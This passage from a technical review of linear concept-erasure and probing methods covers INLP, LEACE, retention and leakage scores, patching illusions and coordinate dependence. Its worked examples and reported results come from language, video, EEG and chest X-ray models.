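| Bracket depth | 0.93 / 0.59 | 0.70 / 0.31 | 0.85 / 0.35 |

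The random drops for bracket depth are large because INLP needed so many directions. In the Transformer it removed 100 out of 128, and deleting any 100 directions does serious harm. A fairer comparison deletes only the first 32, which gives a relative drop of 0.83, compared with 0.04 for 32 random directions.

The drop of 0.83 is about what one would expect if the network lost the depth altogether. Some depths are more common than others at each position in a sequence, so guessing from position alone is right about 24% of the time. Jiang's probe scores use 1/11, or 9%, as chance. On that scale, a network that went from perfect accuracy to guessing by position would show a relative drop of (1 − 0.24)/(1 − 0.09), or about 0.83. The drop of 0.93 at 100 directions means the network did worse than guessing by position, so the larger deletion probably damaged more than the depth information.

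The parity and permutation results are cleaner but less surprising. In all the small architectures, these variables first become fully readable at the last layer, after which only a normalisation step and the output layer remain, so deleting the answer there is bound to ruin the output. The bracket-depth Transformer is more interesting because the deletion takes place at the first layer, and the three layers after it did not make up for the loss.

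### Pretrained models

The activations of Mamba-130M and Pythia-160M have 768 dimensions, and Jiang let INLP remove up to 256 directions. On parity, the relative drop was 0.71 for Pythia and 0.89 for Mamba, while the drop for random subspaces of the same size was less than 0.03. On bracket depth, the drops were 0.92 for Pythia and 0.71 for Mamba, compared with 0.42 and 0.10 for random subspaces.

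Only 4 of the 16 erasure runs brought probe accuracy down to chance before hitting the limit. In Mamba on parity, a new probe still scored 0.635 on average, which is 27% of the way from chance to perfect accuracy, but the network kept only about 11% of its above-chance accuracy. The network made worse use of the remaining information than the new probe did. Some of the damage probably came from disturbing the form in which the network reads parity, as in the (y, y) example, rather than from losing parity itself. However, results varied widely between seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.35 for Pythia's drop on parity.

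### An erasure that did no harm

One seed of the small Mamba on parity had the opposite result. After INLP deleted 23 directions from the last layer, a new probe scored 0.514, almost exactly chance, while the network's accuracy was unaffected. This seed partly explains the network's low average of 0.46 in the table.

This network needs parity because parity is the answer it outputs. Everything after the edit depends only on the edited activations, so they must still contain parity in a form that the probe missed.

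The missing information may even have been linearly decodable. Normalisation divides each activation by a measure of its size, so the activation stays on the same side of any plane through the origin. If the output layer adds no constant, it is therefore itself an accurate linear probe of the edited activations. Logistic regression can miss such a probe because its loss penalises confident mistakes heavily, as in the earlier example of two classes with equal means. If the output layer adds a constant, its decision also depends on the activation's size, which a linear probe cannot compute.

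This seed is direct evidence that a probe scoring at chance does not guarantee that a variable has been erased. The same applies to the leakage check in a retention test. A score of 0.514 for the removed variable would normally be taken as complete removal, but a second decoder could still be using information the first one missed.

### Wrong tensors, weak directions and tied layers

Jiang also found three practical faults that can produce a misleading result without any visible error.

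A probe and an edit may act on different activations. Each layer of these networks adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. Mamba's software returns a layer's output and the earlier total separately, and the activation after the layer is their sum. A researcher who saves only the earlier total is probing the network one layer too early. The difference is 31% of the activation's size in the middle of the network and over 90% at either end. Pythia's software can cause a different mismatch because it applies the final normalisation to the last activation before returning it. An earlier analysis of pretrained Mamba, affected by such a mismatch, suggested that deleting one direction did little harm at any layer. Once the probe and the edit used the same activation, deleting one direction at the 20th of 24 layers caused a relative drop of 46% on bracket depth.

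Standardising the activations before training a probe can produce a direction along which the original activations barely vary. Suppose two uncorrelated coordinates have standard deviations of 0.1 and 1, and a probe gives them equal weight after rescaling. On the original scale its weights are (10, 1), and deleting that direction removes only about 2% of the total variance, whereas deleting a random direction would remove half on average. In pretrained Mamba on parity, the probe's direction carried no more variance than a random one, and deleting it lowered accuracy by only 0.02%. Two other interventions suggest that the network does use parity. Erasing the larger subspace gave the drop of 0.89, and replacing the whole activation at one position in the second-to-last layer with that from another input moved the output 97.5% of the way to the other input's answer. Jiang disregards single-direction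 results when the direction carries less than three times the variance of a random one.

The choice of layer can also be arbitrary. On bracket depth, probes score 1.000 at two to four consecutive layers, so the "best" layer depends on how the software breaks ties. For the small Mamba, tie-breaking picked the third layer for two seeds and the fourth for two others. Deleting the probe's direction gave a relative drop of 0.12 to 0.14 at the third layer and 0.000 at the fourth, which would look like a large difference between seeds if only the average were reported. Jiang instead uses the earliest layer whose score is within half a percentage point of the best.

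### Patches that work through a dormant pathway

Deleting a direction can fail because the variable is still encoded elsewhere, while patching, which replaces part of an activation with its value from another input, can succeed for the wrong reason. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) illustrate the problem with patching in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, using a network that copies a number x. Its hidden activation is h = (x, 0, x), and its output is 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The first coordinate varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero, so only the third carries x to the output.

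Suppose we patch in the value along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which leaves out the third coordinate, from another input x′. The activation becomes ((x + x′)/2, (x′ − x)/2, x), and the output is x′. The patch uses the variation in the first coordinate to activate the second, which is otherwise dormant, so it only appears to have found where the network stores its input.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 on sentences that introduce two people, such as Mary and John, and end just before naming the person John hands something to, so the right completion is "Mary". They trained a single direction in one feed-forward block to change the model's answer as if the two names had swapped places. Patching this direction removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the right name, but patching the whole block increased the preference by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction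 that the block's output weights map to zero, the effect fell to 13.5%. A direction trained in the residual stream gave much more consistent results. Patching it had an effect of 141%, or 128% after a similar correction, compared with 124% for patching the whole activation. They recommend looking for subspaces in the residual stream and checking them with more than the final output.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to calling this an illusion. The third coordinate of the copying network, which everyone agrees is the real pathway, also has a part that the output weights ignore. They calculate that dropping that part leaves only 20% of the effect, while doing the same for the supposedly illusory direction leaves 40%, so in this example the check ranks the two in the wrong order. They also consider the GPT-2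 evidence weak because the patch changed the predicted name in at most 4.2% of cases. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating the copying network's coordinates would exchange the roles of the two pathways. Their argument therefore depends on treating a real network's components, such as its feed-forward blocks, as meaningful units.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) avoid having to decide which pathway is real. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, they compare each learned patch with a patch of the whole activation, which requires no training. They prove that the effects of patching perpendicular parts of the activation approximately add up to the effect of patching the whole. In the copying network, the sum is exact. Patching the third coordinate changes the output by x′ − x, and so does patching (1, 1, 0)/√2. Patching the remaining direction, (1, −1, 0)/√2, changes it by −(x′ − x), so the total is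 x′ − x, the same as the effect of patching the whole activation.

A part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposing effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that patching a learned sentiment direction in a small language model moved the output three times as far as replacing the entire input. Most such excesses disappeared when they changed only the training objective, from rewarding the largest possible effect to matching the effect of the whole input. A large patching effect may reflect how the researcher searched for the direction more than how the network uses it.

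### Damage and the location of a computation

Running the network on edited activations makes its later layers compute from what remains, so it provides evidence, which a retention score cannot, about what those layers use. If a refitted probe is at chance, the network fails at the task, and random deletions of the same size have little effect on performance, the later layers probably depended on something in the deleted subspace.

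That still doesn't show how the network computed the variable. In the earlier example h = (a, b, ab), suppose the later layers detect a mismatch from the third coordinate. Deleting that coordinate would stop them from detecting mismatches, whether the network had computed it by multiplying a by b in an earlier layer or obtained it in some other way. The damage also doesn't identify exactly what the later layers use. Bracket depth is the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing ones, so deleting it from the Transformer's first layer also deletes information about those counts. The later layers might have been using the depth directly or computing it from the counts.

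The layer where deletion does the most damage is also a poor guide to where the model computes a variable. A variable computed early and used late must pass through the layers in between, and deleting it from any of them can break the task. On bracket depth, the best probe for Pythia-160M was at the last of its 12 layers, but deleting one direction did the most damage at the eighth. In pretrained Mamba, the relative drop was 46% at the 20th layer and under 1% at the 24th, where the probe was most accurate. These results from Jiang come from deleting single directions, so the damage may peak at the layer with the fewest redundant copies of the variable.

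A lack of damage at one layer also does not rule out a role elsewhere. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) trained a probe to distinguish texts Pythia-70M had memorised from paraphrases it had not. Deleting the probe's direction at the fourth layer reduced the probe's advantage over a control, which compared two unmemorised paraphrases, from 0.643 to 0.161. The model still recited the texts almost as well as before, and the signal partly returned in later layers. They conclude that the direction is separate from the mechanism that recites the text. However, deleting one direction left some of the signal in place, and later layers could evidently recover more of it from the rest of the activation.

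## Gender, profession and hand contact: does a concept have one subspace?

Two studies from 2026 give reasons to doubt that a variable has a single correct set of directions to delete from a network's activations. Most uses of the nullspace test assume that it does, and that a good method only has to find them.

In *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026) compared several ways of finding a concept's subspace, the set of directions that supposedly holds the information about it. Their text data were short biographies, each labelled with one of 28 professions and one of two genders, which Belrose and colleagues had also used to test LEACE. BERT converted each biography into a single vector. Naowarat and colleagues found the subspaces on one part of the data, trained probes on a second and scored the probes on a third.

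They split each activation into the part inside a subspace and the part outside it, then trained a new probe for the concept on each part. They call the accuracy on the inside part "retention", but inside-subspace accuracy is a clearer name because "retention" could be confused with the share of a target variable's accuracy that survives a removal. Leakage is the accuracy on the outside part. If a subspace fully contains a concept, its inside-subspace accuracy should match the accuracy of a probe on the whole activation, and its leakage should be at the baseline. They also measured how well a probe could read the other concept from each part.

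| Concept (whole activation / baseline) | Source of subspace | Inside-subspace accuracy | Leakage | Accuracy for the other concept outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender (99.1% / 53.5%) | Logistic regression | 99.3% | 98.7% | 74.5% |
| | LEACE | 99.3% | 58.6% | 73.5% |
| | Random directions | 60.3% | 99.1% | 74.7% |
| Profession (74.7% / 30.0%) | Logistic regression | 77.7% | 63.8% | 99.2% |
| | LEACE | 76.0% | 30.0% | 84.9% |
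| | Random directions | 53.4% | 74.3% | 99.1% |

Gender can be decoded from the subspaces found by logistic regression and LEACE as accurately as from the whole activation. Deleting the LEACE subspace brings accuracy close to the baseline, but gender remains almost perfectly decodable after deleting the logistic-regression subspace. Naowarat and colleagues conclude that a concept can have several subspaces with high inside-subspace accuracy, because the activations hold the information redundantly. A description of one such subspace's shape may therefore not apply to the others.

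High accuracy inside a subspace can even be trivial. After BERT was fine-tuned to predict professions, profession could be decoded from a random subspace with 84.1% accuracy, the same as from the whole activation.

### Directions for reading and directions for changing

The two methods give different results because they split the activation differently. The logistic-regression method deletes the same directions it reads from, while LEACE reads with the least-squares weights but subtracts along the covariance directions. The results for profession fit this explanation. LEACE's inside-subspace accuracy equals that of linear discriminant analysis, which uses essentially the least-squares weights, and its leakage equals the leakage from deleting the covariance directions.

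Sometimes no orthogonal split can both isolate a concept in one subspace and leave none of it outside. In the earlier example (S+N, N), the direction (1, −1) recovers S without N, but the orthogonal direction still contains some of S. The direction (1, 0) leaves no S outside, but it mixes S with N.

The two kinds of direction also differ when researchers steer a language model by adding a direction to its activations. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), the direction that best predicted a concept was not the one that best steered the model towards it when side effects were held equal. This held for all six combinations of model and concept at the main layer, and for 59 of 60 combinations in a sweep across layers.

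The choice of subspace can change the result of a nullspace test. When profession is removed using the logistic-regression subspace, gender's retention, the share of its above-baseline accuracy that survives, is 1.00. With LEACE it is (84.9 − 53.5)/(99.1 − 53.5), or 0.69. The 1.00 is weak evidence that gender is independent of profession, because about three quarters of profession's own above-baseline accuracy also survives that projection. When LEACE removes gender instead, profession's retention is 0.97. One reason for the asymmetry is that removing gender takes one direction, while removing 28 professions can take 27.

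### Erasure and encapsulation

LEACE deletes every direction in which the average activation differs between professions. If some professions have mostly male or mostly female biographies, it also removes information about gender, even if BERT stores the two concepts separately. The 0.69 therefore doesn't establish that BERT represents gender partly through profession.

*A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (Guerner, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes this problem using the grammatical number of verbs. It proposes two conditions for a concept's subspace. The part of the activation outside the subspace should carry no information about the concept (erasure), and the part inside should carry all of it (encapsulation). These conditions resemble zero leakage and full inside-subspace accuracy, but the paper measures the information through the language model's own word predictions rather than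 a newly trained probe.

Their counterexample is a language in which 70% of verbs are "goes" and 30% are "walk". One coordinate of the activation stores number and the other stores which verb it is. Deleting the number coordinate doesn't remove the information about number, because "goes" is always singular and "walk" is always plural, so the verb coordinate still reveals the number completely. Removing that information requires deleting both coordinates, which also removes all information about the verb.

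Guerner and colleagues therefore define both conditions on artificial activations. They take the part outside the subspace from one activation and the part inside it from another, chosen at random, and let the model predict a word from the combination. This breaks the correlation between the two parts. In the example, the model can then also produce "walks" and "go", so the verb coordinate provides no information about the predicted word's number, and deleting only the number coordinate counts as complete erasure.

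Guerner and colleagues tested LEACE on GPT-2 and Llama 2 with scores on which 1 is ideal. For verb number, LEACE's single direction scored 0.78 and 0.76 on erasure but only 0.52 and 0.55 on encapsulation. The averages over all their concepts, which included French grammatical gender and opinions in restaurant reviews, were 0.64 and 0.50. The scores could fall short because the correlations led LEACE to the wrong directions or because the models encode the concepts nonlinearly, and the researchers could not tell which.

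### A concept with no compact subspace

LEACE guarantees zero leakage only on the data used to fit it, which is why gender leakage in the biographies was 58.6% rather than 53.5%. Naowarat and colleagues found a much larger gap in HuBERT, a speech model. They fitted LEACE to remove the identities of 40 speakers and tested it on 40 others. A new probe still identified the speaker 54.4% of the time, compared with 79.9% on the whole activation and a baseline of 2.7%. When they fitted LEACE on the probe's training data, leakage fell to the baseline.

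Fitting on 1,172 speakers helped, but leakage fell below 7% only when the subspace had 500 of the 768 dimensions. A subspace that large also contained much of the information about speech sounds, and a probe could identify the sound from it with an error of only 30%. A concept with an open-ended set of values, such as speaker identity, may have no small subspace that both contains it and generalises to new cases.

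### Counting rounds of removal

One could read the number of rounds INLP needs as a measure of how widely a network spreads a concept. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) used a similar count on V-JEPA 2, a Meta model trained to predict missing parts of videos. They estimated that the model encodes a ball's direction of motion in 40 to 50 features where it first becomes readable, and in up to 80 near the output. They cited this as part of their evidence that the model lacks the compact physical variables of a physics engine.

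Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension*, proved that such a count can change when the information stays the same. Let S and N be independent standard normal variables, let the concept be the sign of S, and let the activation be

h = (S + aN, N)

where a is any fixed number. The earlier example is the case a = 1. Subtracting a times the second coordinate from the first always recovers (S, N), so the activations contain the same information for every a, and each linear probe on one version has an exact equivalent on the others. Deleting a single direction is always enough to remove the concept, because setting the first coordinate to zero leaves only N. But INLP needs one round if a = 0 and two rounds for every other value:

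1. The activation's covariance with the concept label points along (1, 0).
2. The weights of a least-squares probe are proportional to (1 + λ, −a), where λ ≥ 0 is the strength of a penalty on large weights.
3. If a = 0, the weights also point along (1, 0). Deleting that direction leaves N, and the procedure stops.
4. If a is not 0, the remaining activations vary along (a, 1 + λ) and still covary with the label. A second probe finds this direction, and deleting it leaves nothing.

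A second theorem covers probes with two outputs, like Joseph and colleagues' probe, which predicts the sine and cosine of an angle. S and N now have two components each, so the activation has four dimensions. The removed rank (the number of independent directions deleted) is two if a = 0 and four otherwise, although deleting two is always enough.

A change of units affects activations and probe weights in opposite ways, so deleting the direction given by the weights produces a different edit for each choice of units. This is also why standardising is risky.

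### When the coordinates make no difference

Jin and colleagues also proved when the whole procedure gives equivalent results in two coordinate systems. Suppose the new activations are z = hA, where h is a row vector and A is an invertible matrix. Three things have to change along with the activations:

- **The probe.** Weights w in the old coordinates must become A⁻¹w in the new ones.
- **The regulariser.** The penalty on large weights must penalise equivalent probes equally.
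- **The metric.** This is the matrix G that determines which weight vectors count as perpendicular. It must become AᵀGA.

If all three change together and the procedure breaks ties consistently, the edited activations correspond after every round, and the scores and the number of rounds are identical. Ordinary Euclidean projection uses the identity matrix as the metric in both systems, which satisfies the condition for a rotation but not for a shear or for rescaling some coordinates more than others.

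The covariance matrix of the activations automatically changes along with the coordinates, as required. With that metric and an unpenalised least-squares probe, the edit for a single numerical variable is the LEACE formula. Jin and colleagues tested the metric on an eight-dimensional activation in which removing two directions is enough to remove the target, deleting one direction per round. After random uneven stretching, Euclidean removal took eight rounds in every trial, while removal with the covariance metric always took two. They stress that any fixed metric works if it is transformed along with the coordinates, so covariance is not the one correct geometry for meaning.

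### Runs with finite data

The theorem assumes unlimited data and a procedure that continues until the probe's weights are exactly zero. A practical stopping rule may end the procedure too early when a is small, because little signal remains for the second probe. Without a penalty, that probe can explain 13% of the label's variance at a = 1 but only 3% at a = 0.25.

Jin and colleagues therefore imitated the video study's procedure on simulated angles, using the same training settings and stopping thresholds. With 4,000 examples, the procedure stopped after one round in all 20 runs without a shear. For the five settings with shear strength *a* between 0.5 and 2, it ran for at least two rounds in all 20 runs of each. The weakest shear, *a* = 0.25, behaved like no shear. The number of rounds also depended on sample size, since with 500 examples, 9 of the 20 runs without a shear continued to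 a second round.

At a = 1 the procedure averaged 5.75 rounds before it failed or reached the limit of eight. Each round deletes two directions, so this would imply more than eleven dimensions, but the space has only four. This is probably because each new probe starts from random weights, and training hardly changes the weights on directions that earlier rounds deleted. The probe's directions then lie partly outside what remains of the activation, so deleting them removes less than it should. Joseph and colleagues doubled the number of rounds to get the dimension for motion direction, and this method can count the same dimensions repeatedly.

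### Hand contact in V-JEPA 2

To test whether the choice of coordinates matters for real activations, Jin and colleagues used photographs labelled for whether a hand is touching something. They ran the images through V-JEPA 2 and took 1,024-dimensional activations from its 21st layer. They applied invertible maps that stretch some directions more than others, rescaled each coordinate to unit variance as researchers usually do, and deleted ten directions. They then reversed the map, so that every probe worked in the original coordinates. They scored each probe by how often it ranked a random contact image above a random non-contact image, where chance is 0.5.

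After ten deletions, a probe scored 0.599 without a map and 0.791 on average with maps that stretch some directions ten times as much as others. The 95% interval for the difference was 0.110 to 0.275. A stricter version used a newly chosen penalty for each map and new probes trained on images from separate videos. The scores were then 0.665 without stretching and 0.776 with it, and stretching gave the higher score in all 25 comparisons. Twenty random rotations made no difference, as the theory predicts.

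This is an exploratory test of the procedure and does not estimate how many dimensions hand contact has. Jin and colleagues tried only five maps at each degree of stretching, and they had already used the validation images to choose the layer and the penalty. The labels are also poor evidence about touch, because the presence of a marked object in the dataset almost determines the label.

In another simulation, they generated 1,024-dimensional random data in which one coordinate determines the label, then removed the label by mean projection. A new probe scored 0.881 after a projection fitted on 100 examples and 0.572 after one fitted on 8,000. Deleting the true coordinate lowered the score to 0.499. Leakage can therefore come entirely from error in estimating the direction, even when the data hold no second copy of the information.

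### What this means for retention scores

Retention has the same dependence on coordinates as the count. Take the activation (S+N, kN), where k sets the units of the second coordinate, and delete the least-squares probe for S once. The share of N's variance that a new probe can recover is

(1 + k²)² / (1 + (1 + k²)²)

which is about 50% for k = 0.1 and 99% for k = 3. N is independent of S in both cases, and only the units have changed. A retention score from Euclidean projection of probe weights therefore means little unless the researcher fixes and reports the coordinates, including whether the activations were raw, standardised or whitened. The penalty, sample size and stopping rule need reporting for the same reason.

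Removing the covariance directions avoids most of this problem. In the example, doing so leaves all of N for every k, because the covariance directions change with the coordinates in the same way as the activations. This is another reason to use mean projection or LEACE, although a penalty on the new probe's weights can still make its score depend on scaling.

A network's input-output behaviour does not single out its own coordinates as the natural ones to use. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, applied invertible maps to the activations before a network's final layer and adjusted that layer's weights to compensate. In a network that recognises handwritten digits, this left the predictions unchanged but changed about 28% of the activations' nearest neighbours.

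### Editing the network in its own coordinates

The reply is stronger when the edited activation passes through the network's later layers. Those layers have fixed weights, and normalisation depends on the activation's size in the network's own coordinates, so a particular edit has a definite effect on the output even if another coordinate system would have suggested a different edit.

Guerner and colleagues ran such an experiment on verb number. They replaced the part of the activation along LEACE's direction with the same part from a context that required a singular or plural verb. GPT-2 and Llama 2 then gave the chosen form the higher probability almost as often as the unedited models give it to the correct form, even though the direction contained only about half of the information about number. The same method failed for grammatical gender in a French version of GPT-2.

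Joseph and colleagues also edited activations, using 20 of their probes to change the direction of motion. A separate probe's average error relative to the new direction fell from 83° to 12°. Jin and colleagues accept this as evidence about the subspace in the model's own coordinates. But the effect was measured only with a probe, so the result does not show that V-JEPA 2 uses those directions.

Even if a direction affects a model's output, other directions may have the same effect. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that geometrically different steering vectors produced equivalent behaviour in two models across five traits.

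In *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection for Modulation*, Malik and ElSherief (2026) used INLP to find subspaces for six personas, including one that uses emoji and one that refuses to answer. They gave Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B maths problems with and without an instruction to adopt the persona, and trained probes to tell the two conditions apart. During generation, they scaled the part of the activation inside the subspace up or down. In Llama, this raised the emoji score by 71% or lowered it by 54%, compared with 30% and 17% for a method that adds a single direction.

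These changes in the generated text are evidence that the subspaces affect the personas, regardless of the choice of coordinates. The reported ranks are harder to interpret. At the 20th layer they range from 18 to 23 in Llama and from 26 to 36 in Qwen, and Malik and ElSherief speculate that Llama's smaller subspaces explain why suppression works more gradually in that model. The two models have unrelated coordinate systems, so by Jin and colleagues' theorem the ranks could differ even if both models encoded the same information about each persona. The ranks also don't measure everything the models encode about a persona. After the removal in Llama, linear probes were close to chance, but one type of nonlinear probe still detected the personas with 73% to 79% accuracy.

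## Linked labels in EEG and X-ray models

Gender's retention of 0.69 after profession was removed was hard to interpret because the two labels are correlated in the biographies. Such a correlation can lower retention even if the network stores the two variables separately. It can also cause a leakage check to pass while the removed variable is still decodable.

### Two labels that agree 80% of the time

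Suppose the target T and the removed variable S are each +1 or −1 equally often and agree in 80% of examples. Suppose also that the network's representation is h = (T, S), with one coordinate for each variable.

The average activation is (0.6, 1) when S = +1 and (−0.6, −1) when S = −1, because T usually has the same sign as S. Mean projection and LEACE both delete the direction between these averages, which lies partly along T. Both leave a single number proportional to T − 0.6S.

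| T | S | Examples per 100 | Activation | T − 0.6S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 40 | (1, 1) | 0.4 |
| +1 | −1 | 10 | (1, −1) | 1.6 |
| −1 | +1 | 10 | (−1, 1) | −1.6 |
| −1 | −1 | 40 | (−1, −1) | −0.4 |

The sign of the remaining number still gives T in every row. But the 80 examples where the labels agree are now at ±0.4 instead of ±1, so a little noise can flip their sign. If each coordinate of the original activation has independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.6, a linear probe's accuracy for T falls from about 96% to 77%. Retention is 0.59, even though T had its own coordinate in the original activation.

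The edited activation passes the leakage check on S because the remaining number averages zero for both values of S, so logistic regression gives it a weight of zero. But when T = +1, the number is 0.4 if S = +1 and 1.6 if S = −1, so anyone who knows T can read off S. Even with the noise, the number correctly ranks 89% of pairs that share T = +1 but differ in S, compared with 99% for the second coordinate before the edit. The edited activation therefore has conditional leakage, meaning that it still contains information about the removed variable, S, beyond what T provides.

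INLP does worse. Without noise, the least-squares probe for S puts all its weight on the second coordinate, and deleting that coordinate leaves T untouched. It would be good to stop there, but T alone predicts S 80% of the time, so a new probe still beats the baseline and INLP deletes T as well. This happens because INLP requires S to be unreadable, and T carries information about S.

A better linear eraser therefore doesn't help much, since a refitted linear probe scores about the same after any edit that deletes the same directions. Holsteg, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) proved in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* that the probe's predictions are identical if it has no penalty on large weights and a unique best fit. The proof also covers their own covariance-preserving method, SPLINCE (then called SPLICE). In their experiments, SPLINCE beat LEACE as the two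 labels became more strongly linked, but they refitted the classifier with a penalty.

### Why a probe uses the wrong feature

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved a related result for methods that remove the directions given by a probe's weights from the activation. They assume that the activation has separate coordinates for the target and the concept to be removed, and that the concept's coordinates predict it perfectly. Under these assumptions, a probe for the concept can still use the target's coordinates, even though they cannot improve its accuracy.

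This happens because common training methods favour a wide margin, the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest example. An example with four activations shows the effect, with the target's feature as the first coordinate and the concept's as the second. Two are hard cases, (1, 0.5) and (−1, −0.5), where the concept's feature is weak and the labels agree. Two are easy cases, (−1, 3) and (1, −3), where the concept's feature is strong and the labels disagree. A probe that uses only the concept's feature classifies the concept perfectly with a margin of 0.5. A probe with weights proportional to (5, 4) is also perfect, and its margin is about 1.09. Training for the widest margin therefore gives more weight to the target's feature than to the concept's.

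Kumar and colleagues show that this happens whenever the target's features separate the concept's classes among the examples nearest the clean probe's boundary. Deleting the tilted direction then mixes the two sets of features. Later projections can't undo the mixing, and with enough rounds INLP can delete the entire representation.

They tested this by training each classifier only on examples with the same value of the concept, so it could not learn to rely on differences in it. One classifier decided whether a sentence contradicts another, and the concept was the presence of negation words such as "never". Removing the concept should not have lowered accuracy. The two labels are unrelated when they agree on 50% of examples, and at every higher level of agreement they tried, INLP reduced this classifier to random guessing. On two Twitter datasets, accuracy fell below 60% when the labels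 were correlated. A researcher using amnesic probing would have concluded that these classifiers relied on the concept.

Stopping INLP early can leave a classifier more sensitive to the concept being removed than it was at the start. In a synthetic task, the classifier detected number words and the concept was sentence length. When the two labels agreed on 80% of examples, the classifier's accuracy began to drop after several rounds of INLP. By then, changing a sentence's length shifted the predicted probability by about 25%, more than before any removal.

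### When each person has only one label

The link is strongest when the removed variable completely determines the target. Medical datasets often have this structure because each person either has a diagnosis or doesn't, so a person's identity determines their diagnosis.

Lin, Wu and Jung (2026), in *The Identity Trap in EEG Foundation Models*, studied LaBraM, CBraMod and REVE, three networks pretrained on electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. A classifier built on these networks might detect a disease, or it might recognise stable traits of individual people that correlate with the label. An earlier evaluation, which had the same people in the training and test data, reported 90% accuracy at detecting chronic stress. When Lin and colleagues put different people in the training and test data, the three networks scored between 43% and 50%.

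They then erased identity with LEACE, treating each person as a class, and decoded the clinical label again. With k people, this deletes k − 1 directions, so 36 people cost 35 of the 200 dimensions in LaBraM and CBraMod or of the 512 in REVE. They used four datasets:

- **EEGMAT:** 36 people, each recorded at rest and while doing mental arithmetic.
- **SleepDep:** 36 people, each recorded when rested and after 24 hours without sleep.
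- **ADFTD:** 36 people with Alzheimer's disease and 29 healthy people, each recorded once.
- **Stress:** 17 people with 70 recordings, labelled from a questionnaire. For 14 of them the label never changed.

The result is meaningful only for EEGMAT and SleepDep, where each person contributes to both classes. LEACE gives every person the same average activation, but the difference between a person's two recordings can remain. In ADFTD, each person is either a patient with Alzheimer's disease or a healthy control, so giving everyone the same average also makes the two class averages equal, and no linear probe can do better than a constant prediction. Retention would be zero whether the network detects the disease from a genuine brain signal or only recognises the patients.

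The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over classes. The last column is the change in accuracy for the clinical label, in percentage points.

| Dataset (chance for identity) | Network | Identity before | Identity after, linear probe | Identity after, nonlinear probe | Change for label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEGMAT (2.8) | LaBraM | 79.6 | 0.0 | 1.6 | +12.0 |
| | CBraMod | 70.5 | 0.0 | 2.5 | +6.0 |
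| | REVE | 99.5 | 0.0 | 3.3 | +7.4 |
| SleepDep (2.8) | LaBraM | 73.2 | 0.1 | 4.3 | +1.9 |
| | CBraMod | 73.2 | 0.4 | 5.5 | +0.9 |
| | REVE | 97.3 | 1.1 | 56.4 | +7.4 |
| ADFTD (1.5) | LaBraM | 93.4 | 0.3 | 1.5 | undefined |
| | CBraMod | 90.6 | 0.3 | 1.4 | undefined |
| | REVE | 99.4 | 0.6 | 11.5 | undefined |
| Stress (6–7) | LaBraM | 64.7 | 4.2 | 6.9 | undefined |
| | CBraMod | 59.0 | 4.0 | 5.2 | undefined |
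| | REVE | 98.0 | 5.3 | 40.0 | undefined |

In the paired datasets, erasing identity made the label easier to decode. For LaBraM on EEGMAT, accuracy rose from 75.5% to 87.5%, a retention of 1.47. Differences between individuals presumably acted as noise for a probe trained on a few dozen people. The SleepDep gains mean less because the probes started at about 55%, barely above chance.

The same procedure raised accuracy by 4 to 27 points for all three networks on three more paired datasets where earlier research had established an EEG marker for the label. On two datasets without an established marker, it lowered accuracy in five of six cases, once by 18 points. Lin and colleagues report that all 12 results with an established marker were positive, which would happen by chance about once in 4,000 times if the results were independent. But the three networks share the same recordings, and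 if each of the four datasets is counted only once, the chance is one in 16.

There are two reasons to doubt that identity was gone. A nonlinear probe could still identify people from REVE's edited activations 56.4% of the time on SleepDep and 40.0% on Stress, so REVE's gain on SleepDep doesn't show that the label is independent of identity. The linear scores are also suspiciously far below chance, as one would expect if LEACE was fitted on the recordings used to test the probes. Each person's training and test recordings would then together average to the common mean, so if the training recordings lay on one side of it, the test recordings would lie on the other. In that case, identity might be easier to decode in new people, as it was for new speakers in the speech model HuBERT.

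### Chest tubes and collapsed lungs

Labels in medical images are often strongly linked without one determining the other. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* uses CANDID-PTX, which contains 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The target is pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, and the removed variable is the presence of a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat it. Of the images with a tube, 88% show a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of those without. In the study's scenario, a hospital shares a network's activations so that others can detect pneumothorax, but wants to hide which patients have been treated.

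The diagnosis alone predicts treatment well, with an AUROC of 0.886. The AUROC is the share of pairs in which a score ranks an image with a tube above one without, and chance is 0.5. Conditional leakage is the information about treatment that the activations add to the diagnosis, so the study measures it among images with the same diagnosis.

A short argument shows why LEACE can't remove it while keeping the target readable. Take any linear score for pneumothorax, with average g₁ when the disease is present and g₀ when it is absent. Suppose there is no linear leakage, so that these averages are the same with and without a tube. The average score of images with a tube then exceeds that of images without one by

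(0.88 − 0.11)(g₁ − g₀)

LEACE forces this difference to be zero. Since 0.88 and 0.11 differ, g₁ must equal g₀, so the score does not reflect the average difference between sick and healthy lungs. A linear score that still detects pneumothorax must therefore also depend on the tube within at least one diagnosis.

The main network, RAD-DINO, was trained on chest X-rays. After LEACE, a linear probe for the tube scored exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit the edit. On new patients, the best probe without access to the diagnosis scored 0.804, which might look harmless because it is below 0.886. With the diagnosis held fixed, the AUROC was 0.771. Most of this came from a small neural network, as logistic regression reached only 0.606.

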